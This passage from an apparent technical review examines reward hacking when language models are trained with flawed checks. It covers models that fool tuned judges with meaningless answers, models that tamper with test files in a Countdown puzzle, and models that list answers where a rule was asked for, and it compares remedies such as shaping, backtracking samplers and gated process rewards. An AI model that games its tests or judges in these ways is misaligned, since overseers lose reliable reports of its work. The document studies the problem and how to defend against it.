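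To detect hacking, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to 1,000 sampled training questions at each checkpoint. This grade, called the oracle reward, is an estimate of the true reward. It stayed close to the training reward for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged and the oracle reward fell steeply, because the model had learned that the tuned judge would accept answers with no mathematical content. On a second mathematics dataset, the two rewards diverged at step 400, and the best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone.

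In a run on general science questions, they separated after about 200 steps and the gap reached roughly 0.2. If each answer is scored 1 or 0, that means about one answer in five was wrongly rewarded. The model's best score on the science test GPQA-Diamond was 35.9%, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with rules alone.

An ordinary benchmark can miss this kind of failure. In the first version of the paper, the hacked run on DeepScaleR averaged 58.1, almost level with 58.3 for the untuned judge. Much of that score came from a lucky single attempt at one competition test. When Huang and colleagues averaged 32 attempts, the hacked run's score on that test fell from 77.5 to 62.2. This lowered its overall average to 55.6, which was still measured before the collapse.

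Huang and colleagues also attacked the judges directly with 13 kinds of misleading answer. One kind of meaningless text fooled the untuned judge 20.8% of the time and the tuned one 10.6%, yet the models exploited only the tuned judge during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models they trained weren't strong enough to exploit the untuned judge. But the same starting model did exploit the tuned one, so strength alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The judges also received different prompts, and chance may have contributed. Each iteration produced 8,192 traces, or about 3.7 million in 450 iterations, so even a one-in-a-million exploit would probably have appeared a few times. GRPO would strongly reinforce such an exploit if the other seven traces in its group failed.

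*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a checker in this way before training starts. Such tests can find weaknesses, but these results suggest they don't reliably predict which ones a model will exploit. xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning, was the most resistant judge. The attacks shown in the main results fooled its two versions at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained with the larger version, the training and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004. The run lasted about 550 steps, only 100 more than it took the model to exploit the tuned judge.

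### A puzzle in which the model can alter the test

Hacking is hard to study when measuring the true reward requires another fallible judge. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this by building a test environment around the Countdown number puzzle. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the solution reaches the original target with the original numbers and follows the rules. A program computes both exactly, but training uses only the proxy and a small format reward. Hacking means the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0, which requires tampering with one of the files.

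Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then tried a common method in which the model first imitates solutions from a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. This filter let through fewer than 200 examples (about 1.2%) in which o4-mini had tampered with the files. After imitating this data, the models still almost never hacked. But several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finished with a hacking rate of 96.3%. When the researchers removed the bad examples first, the same model's hacking rate stayed near zero and about 78% of its answers were truly correct, the best result of any condition.

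This is strong evidence that the examples caused the later hacking, since the rest of the procedure was the same. It also shows the risk of filtering data with a flawed check, because any example that wrongly passes the check stays in the data.

Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20%. To see whether more contamination would change this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained on a higher share of hacks generally started hacking earlier. Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% at every level, even though the 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data. The proportion of hacks therefore seems to matter more than the number. But the smaller sets also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have been less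 able to solve problems honestly.

Two remedies worked well without lowering true performance: cleaning the data before fine-tuning, and reducing the reward whenever a program detected tampering. Forbidding tampering in the prompt also reduced hacking, but the stricter wording drove the true reward to zero. In GRPO, the penalty works only if the model sometimes solves the puzzle honestly. If a penalised hack earns 0.25 and every honest attempt in the group earns 0, the hack still gets the highest advantage.

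The behaviour also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a model judge checked for solutions written only to pass the visible tests. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed those tests, the share of such shortcuts rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards.

### Adding demonstrations to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used the same puzzle to test whether examples could restrain hacking during reinforcement learning. Their method trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the first model's own output. The reward is the product

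$$R=V\cdot D$$

where *V* is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise, and *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, and 10% of them were hacks.

After imitating these demonstrations, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved about 20% of the puzzles. Training on the product raised this to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward, and the hacking rate was about 1%. Training on *V* alone produced hacking rates above 96%, whether the KL coefficient was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty suggests why these coefficients didn't help, since even at 0.01 one extra point of reward multiplies a trace's odds by e¹⁰⁰.

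Hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues think that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the model's own work. If hacks made up 90% of the model's passing answers and 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator would give a hack a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest answer a score of 0.9.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the final rate of 1%. An ideal discriminator would score hacks and honest answers equally once hacks fell to 10% of the model's passing answers, and would favour hacks below 10%. The actual discriminator must have scored hacks lower than an ideal one would, which was fortunate here but may not happen in other tasks. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't always prevent hacking.

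Adding *V* and *D* instead of multiplying them made little difference when the task was to fix bugs in programs, but gave much worse results on the puzzle. A hack that the discriminator recognises still earns the point for passing the test under a sum, while it earns almost nothing under a product.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A model can also exploit a check without altering it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The ordinary check applies the model's rule to the trains in the question and accepts the rule if it gives the correct direction for every train, so the check also accepts an answer that just lists the eastbound trains.

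Their isomorphic perturbation test renames every train and car but keeps the colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names doesn't. An answer that passes the ordinary check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut. The table shows how many shortcuts some of the models took on 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
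| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |

Most shortcuts were on the harder tasks. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, because none of the other models took any. However, two OLMo-3 models with such training also took none, and OpenAI's models are only assumed to have had it. GPT-5 nano took nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts, so the overall trends depend heavily on one model.

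Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check and one with renaming built into the check. Under the ordinary check, the scores with and without renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, the score without renaming kept rising while the score with renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. When the check included renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

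The study covers only one kind of logic puzzle, but the idea would transfer to arithmetic if a program could rerun a trace with different numbers. This would expose the error in the cookie trace that adds four and two, because with eight batches the right answer is 12, but adding eight and two gives 10.

### Why did some models not hack?

The most careful negative result comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which fixed its main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained small models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding one group using the original tests (about three per task) and the other using a much stricter set (about 105 per task). After 400 steps, the main model's scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points between the groups, with an upper bound of 0.75.

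The loose tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang audited 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward but failed the strict tests, and confirmed that nearly half were wrong. But the share of such cases was already at its usual level in the first few training steps, and it didn't grow when training lasted twice as long. The untrained models already made the same errors. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests. This fits the earlier calculation in which accepted traces keep their original proportions.

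The GSM8K models trained to write more lines also showed no clear padding, though that audit was a weak test. The table compares these runs with the runs where hacking appeared.

| Training run | Model size | First clear hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code, after contaminated examples | 7–8 billion | Within 100 steps, in most models |
| Tuned judge, general science | 7 billion | About step 200 |
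| Train puzzles, ordinary check | 7 billion | About step 250 |
| Tuned judge, mathematics | 7 billion | Steps 400–450 |
| Line count on GSM8K | 3 billion | None found by step 500 |
| Loose programming tests | 1–1.5 billion | None by step 800 |

Model size does not consistently predict which models exploit a flawed check, although it seems to explain the pattern in this table. On the train puzzles, the smallest GPT-5 model took the most shortcuts. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to hack without any bad examples, while an 8-billion-parameter one resisted even after seeing them.

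Training length matters in some cases. The tuned judge would have looked safe if Huang and colleagues had stopped at step 400 on DeepScaleR. OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3, took shortcuts that OLMo-3 didn't. If a model doesn't exploit a check within 500 steps, that is therefore only weak evidence that it wouldn't in a longer run. Step counts aren't directly comparable across runs, though, because the number of traces sampled per step varies.

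A correctness reward helps only if the model can't exploit it too. The tuned judge was part of the correctness reward. In the GSM8K search, a program instead compared answers with the reference, so padding could not make a wrong answer count as right, but three of those runs still collapsed.

Two other differences seem to explain more. The first is how likely the model is to try the exploit at the start. Cleaning the data in Countdown-Code changed little besides this likelihood, and it prevented the hacking. The second is whether a single trick works on many problems. Tampering with the test works on every puzzle, and meaningless text could fool the tuned judge on many questions. But in Zhang's experiment, the largest group of wrongly rewarded errors contained 55 programs, all different, so a model that learned one of them would gain little on other tasks. Systematic errors may be more dangerous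 in arithmetic too. Zhang cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives led to anything from an early plateau to collapse, depending more on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate.

By this standard, a line count is easy to exploit because filler raises the score on every problem, though a cap limits the gain. Recomputing equations has a similar weakness, because irrelevant sums can raise the score on any problem. Comparing intermediate values with a reference is probably safer, because the values differ between problems and the model can't earn credit by repeating the same text.

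## Can a rough score guide the work without changing what counts as success?

A line count does harm when it becomes part of the goal. It might be safer to use it only as a hint about which unfinished traces to spend more effort on, and to base the final score on the answer alone. How well this works depends on what the hint measures and how the search or training uses it.

### The chance of finishing correctly

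The ideal score for a partial computation is the probability that the model, continuing from there, ends with the right answer. In reinforcement learning this is the value of the trace so far. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should be the change in this probability. Suppose a model solves the bakery problem 60% of the time, and its chances then develop as follows:

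| Trace | Start | After line 1 | After line 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 96, 26, 13 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Wrong plan: 96, 166, 83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |

The three steps of the correct trace receive rewards of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. The three steps of the wrong plan receive 0.10, −0.65 and −0.05, so the largest penalty falls on the line that adds the 70 rolls, even though that line passed recomputation. A line of filler leaves the probability about the same and receives no reward.

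This score measures how likely a partial solution is to lead to the right answer, not whether its steps are correct. If a model writes 12 × 8 = 76 but usually notices the mistake, the score drops only slightly. Setlur and colleagues accept this, since a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. In the cookie problem, a trace that adds four and two scores highly because it is about to reach the right number. This is a drawback of judging continuations only by their answers.

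Setlur and colleagues use the change in probability because the probability itself also gives a step credit for the work before it. In their example, a search keeps two partial solutions at a time. The first has a 60% chance of success, and its possible next steps lead to 55%, 50% and 70%. The second has a 30% chance, and its next steps lead to 50%, 35% and 25%. If the search ranks steps by probability alone, it keeps the steps to 70% and 55%, even though the step to 55% lowers the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues instead add a multiple α of the change to the probability. With any α above 0.2, the search keeps the step from 30% to 50% instead of the one from 60% to 55%. It accepts a slightly lower probability now to avoid relying on two continuations of the same partial solution.

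If the score measures how a step changes the chance of success for the model being trained, the expected update points in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. The chance before the step is the same whatever the model writes next, so subtracting it can't favour one step over another. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress by the chances of a second model, the prover.

A good prover is neither too weak nor too strong. One option is to give the original model *K* tries and keep the best, which turns a success rate of *q* into 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. Two steps that leave a weak model with chances of 5% and 1% are hard to tell apart, but with four tries the chances become 18.5% and 3.9%. With 32 tries, steps at 50% and 30% both rise above 99.9%, so they are also hard to tell apart. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it,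 the model learned to only rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so every one earned a high score.

Estimating these probabilities exactly would require finishing each partial trace many times, so the researchers trained networks to predict them. On MATH, adding the step rewards to reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by over 7 points compared with outcome rewards alone. The smaller model also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the samples. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The accuracy gains are much larger than the one or two points that exact checks on intermediate values added in code, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

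### A score that cancels

Few hand-written checks come close to estimating a probability of success. Probabilistic programmers can use a cruder score without changing the final result. Stuhlmüller and colleagues show this with a program that guesses the source of an observed 7. It picks two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 1 to 8, and flips a coin to decide which produced the observation. A search that picks *x* first gets no guidance until the end.

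As soon as the rewritten program picks *x*, it adds a heuristic factor that subtracts the distance between *x* and 7 from the run's log-weight. A second factor adds the same distance back at the end. A run with *x* = 4 has its weight multiplied by e⁻³, about 0.05, and later by e³, about 20, so its final weight is unchanged. Without the second factor the result would be wrong, because *x* need not be near 7 when the coin flip selects *y*.

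A search over arithmetic traces could use a count of intermediate numbers in the same way. It could multiply a trace's weight by e^0.5 for each intermediate number, then divide out the accumulated factor when the trace ends. The count would influence which traces survive the early rounds without changing the target distribution, which the answer check alone would define.

The later factor can't cancel a weight of zero, so the early factor must always be positive. The search also works with a finite number of candidates. If it starts with 16, the early factor may eliminate every run with *x* = 4 before the later factor can restore their weight. If only one of those runs survives, the later factor multiplies its weight by 20. The target distribution stays the same, but a misleading early factor can make the approximation to it much worse.

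### The same idea for rewards

The counterpart for rewards is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Let Φ be any score for a trace so far, let *s* be the trace before a step and *s′* the trace after it, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. The bonus for the step is

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this bonus never changes which behaviour is best. With γ = 1, the reason is visible in the sum over a whole trace, where everything between the first and last terms cancels:

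$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Suppose Φ rises by 0.5 with each intermediate number and drops to 0 when the trace ends. A plain bonus of 0.5 per number would add 1.5 to the reward for a trace with three numbers and 4.5 for one with nine. Shaping adds the same amounts along the way but subtracts them at the end, so both totals are zero and padding gains nothing. The best model under a KL penalty also stays the same, because adding the same amount to every trace's reward only changes the constant *Z*.

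The drop to zero at the end is essential. If a developer leaves it out, the total for nine numbers is 4.5 again, and the shaped reward is just the plain bonus given in parts.

The bonus is safe because it has the same total for every trace, but this also means it has no effect in basic GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and so removes the bonus. Shaping can help only if the training method assigns credit step by step.

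Even then, its effect depends on how good Φ is. Suppose each step receives the sum of all rewards from that point on, as in the process version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* tested, but without the normalisation. The shaped sum is then the answer score minus Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is fixed before the model writes the step, subtracting it doesn't favour one step over another on average, but it changes how noisy the updates are. If Φ is the probability of success, the line that introduces the wrong plan gets 0 − 0.70, and the harmless division after it gets only 0 − 0.05. If Φ is half a point per number, it is a poor predictor of the result and mostly adds noise.

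Setlur and colleagues train with a rule that credits each step with its own change in the prover's chances but leaves out the later changes that would cancel it, so the rule is not shaping in this strict sense. The choice of prover can therefore affect what the model learns, which is the source of the method's benefit, but the guarantee no longer applies. A step could earn a bonus for helping the prover even if it hurts the model's own chances. Their analysis requires that the steps that help the prover not differ too much from those that help the model.

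### Small errors over many steps

Search programs usually have only an approximate score, which can fail even when it is close to the true value everywhere. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies samplers that write text one piece at a time, choosing each piece in proportion to its probability under the model multiplied by the score of the text with that piece added. With exact scores, the sampler produces the reweighted distribution from the start of this report.

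Their first counterexample is a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with a final check that rejects any string containing a c. Every accepted string should be equally likely. Suppose the score is exact except that it is 10% too high after each a. The sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters has about two extra a's, which is hard to notice. A string of 10,000 has about 238 extra, nearly five standard deviations, and the sampler's output hardly overlaps with the target distribution. The error grows with length because the sampler favors a by the same 10% at every choice.

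In their second example, the score depends on every choice except the latest, so it can't help the sampler make that choice, although it could reveal a bad one a step later. Arithmetic has similar cases, such as the slip 12 × 8 = 87, which a test for whole numbers catches only when the trace reaches 8.5 bags. A sampler that only moves forward can't use that late information.

Their remedy, VGB, lets the sampler undo earlier steps. It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for approximate counting. From any partial text, the walk can remove the last piece or add a new one. The chance of removal is proportional to the current score, and the chance of each addition is proportional to its probability under the model times the score of the resulting text. (In the version they analyse, the walk also stays put half the time.) With exact scores, the walk is as likely to go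 back as forward. If a partial text scores 0.8 but all its continuations score 0.1, the walk goes back eight times out of nine when it moves.

Errors in the intermediate scores have less effect because, in the long run, the walk visits each finished text in proportion to its probability under the model times its final score. The intermediate scores affect how long the walk spends among unfinished texts but, like heuristic factors that cancel, they don't affect how often it visits one finished text relative to another.

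The main theorem assumes that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the final check is exact. For a text of *H* pieces, the number of moves needed to come within δ of the target distribution is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$$

Scores that are off by a factor of two raise this bound by a factor of 16, but they don't limit the accuracy the walk can eventually reach. A single run may end on an unfinished text. Repeating the run until it ends on a finished one brings the total computation to about *H*³, which a modification reduces to *H*².

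Both assumptions matter for arithmetic checks. If the final check is also flawed, the walk won't reach the right distribution however long it runs, although Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for scores that are accurate on average. A line count doesn't satisfy the first assumption because it gives a positive score to traces with almost no chance of success, and no moderate ε bounds that error.

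In tests with trained scores, VGB was closer to the target than the forward-only sampler on the three-letter task, and its advantage grew with length. It also gave a better combination of accuracy and variety on strings of balanced brackets. When writing test cases for a Python function, it matched the correct spread of lengths better, but the types and variety of the test cases were about the same. In one test with a hand-written check, a small Qwen model had to write a sentence without the letter "e". The score was zero if an "e" had appeared and otherwise rose as fewer tokens remained. A model judge rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than the forward-only sampler's. The improvements mostly required more computation, and none of the tests used mathematical word problems.

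### Hand-written checks for Sudoku

VGB can correct an early mistake only by erasing everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) extends it to models that start with every position blank and fill positions in any order, so the sampler can erase any single position. In a test of repairing faulty bracket strings with a trained score, this raised accuracy from 25.6% to 99.4%. The paper also tests a version with momentum, which tends to keep filling or keep erasing instead of reversing direction at random.

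Two of their tasks used simple hand-written checks. For Sudoku, the check returns 1 if the grid so far breaks no rule and 0 otherwise. For the letter task, it returns 1 if the text so far contains no "e". The table gives the success rates. The first row is for a single attempt, and the methods in the other rows could each use up to about as much computation as 16 ordinary attempts.

| Method | No letter "e" | Sudoku solved |
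|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Best of 16 finished attempts | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Guidance without erasing | 100.0% | 86.9% |
| Guidance with erasing | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Guidance with erasing and momentum | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On the letter task, checking the partial text is almost enough to guide the writing, because a text without an "e" can nearly always continue without one. All three guided methods succeeded every time, and a model judge rated their writing about equally. A partly filled Sudoku grid can obey every rule and still have no solution, so the same kind of check is a weaker predictor of the final result.

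The check alone can't explain the drop from 92.9% to 86.9%. Every stage of a correct solution passes the check, so removing only the digits that break a rule should make each correct path at least as likely as before. The drop probably comes from another difference between the samplers, such as the order in which they fill the squares, or from chance. In the table, plain erasing did no better than the unguided model on Sudoku, and checking 16 finished grids did almost as well as the best guided method.

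### How far to trust a verifier

A developer can also set how strongly a score affects the search. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, raise the verifier's score *V* to a power α, so that the target becomes

$$P_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto P(y\mid x)\,V(y\mid x)^\alpha$$

At α = 0 the verifier has no effect on the search. At α = 1, if *V* is an accurate probability that the trace is correct, the target is the model's own distribution over correct traces. Larger values of α magnify differences in score. A trace scored 0.9 is favoured over one scored 0.6 by a factor of 1.5 at α = 1, about 58 at α = 10 and over 3,000 at α = 20. If the reward is log *V*, α plays the same role as 1/β in training with a KL penalty.

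The method uses two trained scores for each proposed step: whether the step is correct, and whether the trace is likely to end correctly. It accepts the step with a probability equal to the product of the scores raised to the power α. After five rejections, it picks one of the five rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five traces this way and takes a majority vote on the answer. The table shows average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two mathematics benchmarks and three others covering science, common sense and logic.

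| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One trace | 47.9% |
| Majority vote of 25 traces | 56.2% |
| The same, with votes weighted by the verifier | 59.4% |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% |
| Beam search on likely success, with a vote | 60.7% |
| Verifier-guided sampling, α = 1 | 59.5% |
| α = 5 | 61.9% |
| α = 10 | 63.1% |
| α = 20 | 62.5% |

Beam search on step correctness did worse overall than writing a single trace. It did better on both mathematics benchmarks but much worse on the other three, which the verifier had not been trained for. Widening the beam made results worse on science questions and olympiad problems, as expected when a search keeps only the highest of many noisy scores. Sampling in proportion to the score gives traces that the verifier undervalues some chance of being selected.

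α = 1 would be the right setting if the scores were accurate probabilities and the aim were a faithful sample of correct traces. The better results at 10 suggest that the scores differed too little between good and bad steps, or that a majority vote benefits from a more concentrated sample. The differences between 5, 10 and 20 are small, and Fadeeva and colleagues compared them on the benchmarks they report, so the best value could differ elsewhere. At α = 1, the sampler also rejected all five proposals in about 46% of steps, so it often relied on an approximation to the target.

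### Gates, caps and fallbacks

Most developers who add a process score to GRPO use simpler safeguards. One is a correctness gate, which gives the bonus only to traces with a right answer, so padding a wrong trace gains nothing. But the gate also removes the partial credit that methods like Soft-RLVR give to near misses, and a badly chosen bonus can still harm training. One of the three training collapses in the GSM8K search came from a bonus for short working that only right answers could earn.

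Capping a bonus keeps right answers ahead of wrong ones if the bonus's range is smaller than the smallest gap between their scores before the bonus. The line count in the GSM8K search barely meets this condition. Leaving out format scores, a right answer with one line of working gets 3 + 1 = 4, and an answer that is 10% off with three lines gets 0.9 + 3 = 3.9. But if all the answers in a group have the same score before the bonus, a cap doesn't limit the bonus's influence, because GRPO rescales the scores within the group.

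*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does nearly the reverse of a correctness gate. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the answers determine the update. If all the answers are wrong, a trained reward model scores the steps, and those scores determine the update. If all the answers are right, the step scores are not used. The table compares what determines the update under each rule.

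| Rule | All answers wrong | Mixed answers | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | The bonus | Answer and bonus, either of which can win | The bonus |
| Bonus with a low enough cap | The bonus | Right answers stay ahead | The bonus |
| Correctness gate | No update from rewards | Right answers stay ahead | The bonus |
| Shaped bonus, one total per trace | No update from rewards | The answer | No update from rewards |
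| VeriGate | Step scores | The answer | No update from rewards |

Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models. The averages below, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, are calculated from its accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answers only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every question | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
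| Separate step scores, on every question | 21.7% |
| Separate step scores, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the process scores to groups with no right answer made by far the largest difference. Scoring steps separately instead of multiplying their scores into one total added about one more point. The paper's headline improvement of 20% is an average of relative gains. In absolute terms, VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points and Dr. GRPO by 1.2. More than two-thirds of the 3.0 points came from one benchmark, AMC. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points, and about a third of that came from solving one more AIME problem.

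The rule relies heavily on the process scorer when problems are hard. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH questions and 82.9% of those in a harder set. On these questions, checking the final answer gives every attempt the same result, so it can't offset any errors in the process scorer.

VeriGate's summing of scores may also favour long traces. Each step receives the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to every step of two wrong traces, one with three steps and the other with nine. The first step then receives 3 in the short trace and 9 in the long one. After normalisation, every step of the short trace has a negative advantage, while the first five steps of the long one have positive advantages, up to 1.81. Agrawal and colleagues prove that inflating all these sums equally doesn't change the advantages, but extra steps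 inflate some sums more than others. Adding up changes in the score instead of the scores themselves, as in shaping, would avoid this.

A second reward model, which had played no part in the training, also scored the models on a set of hard questions. The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from its own scorer but only 0.03 from the second one, a clear sign of reward hacking. VeriGate's averages were 0.20 and 0.14, a much smaller gap. But the two models answered almost the same share of these questions correctly, 1.7% for the product and 1.6% for VeriGate.
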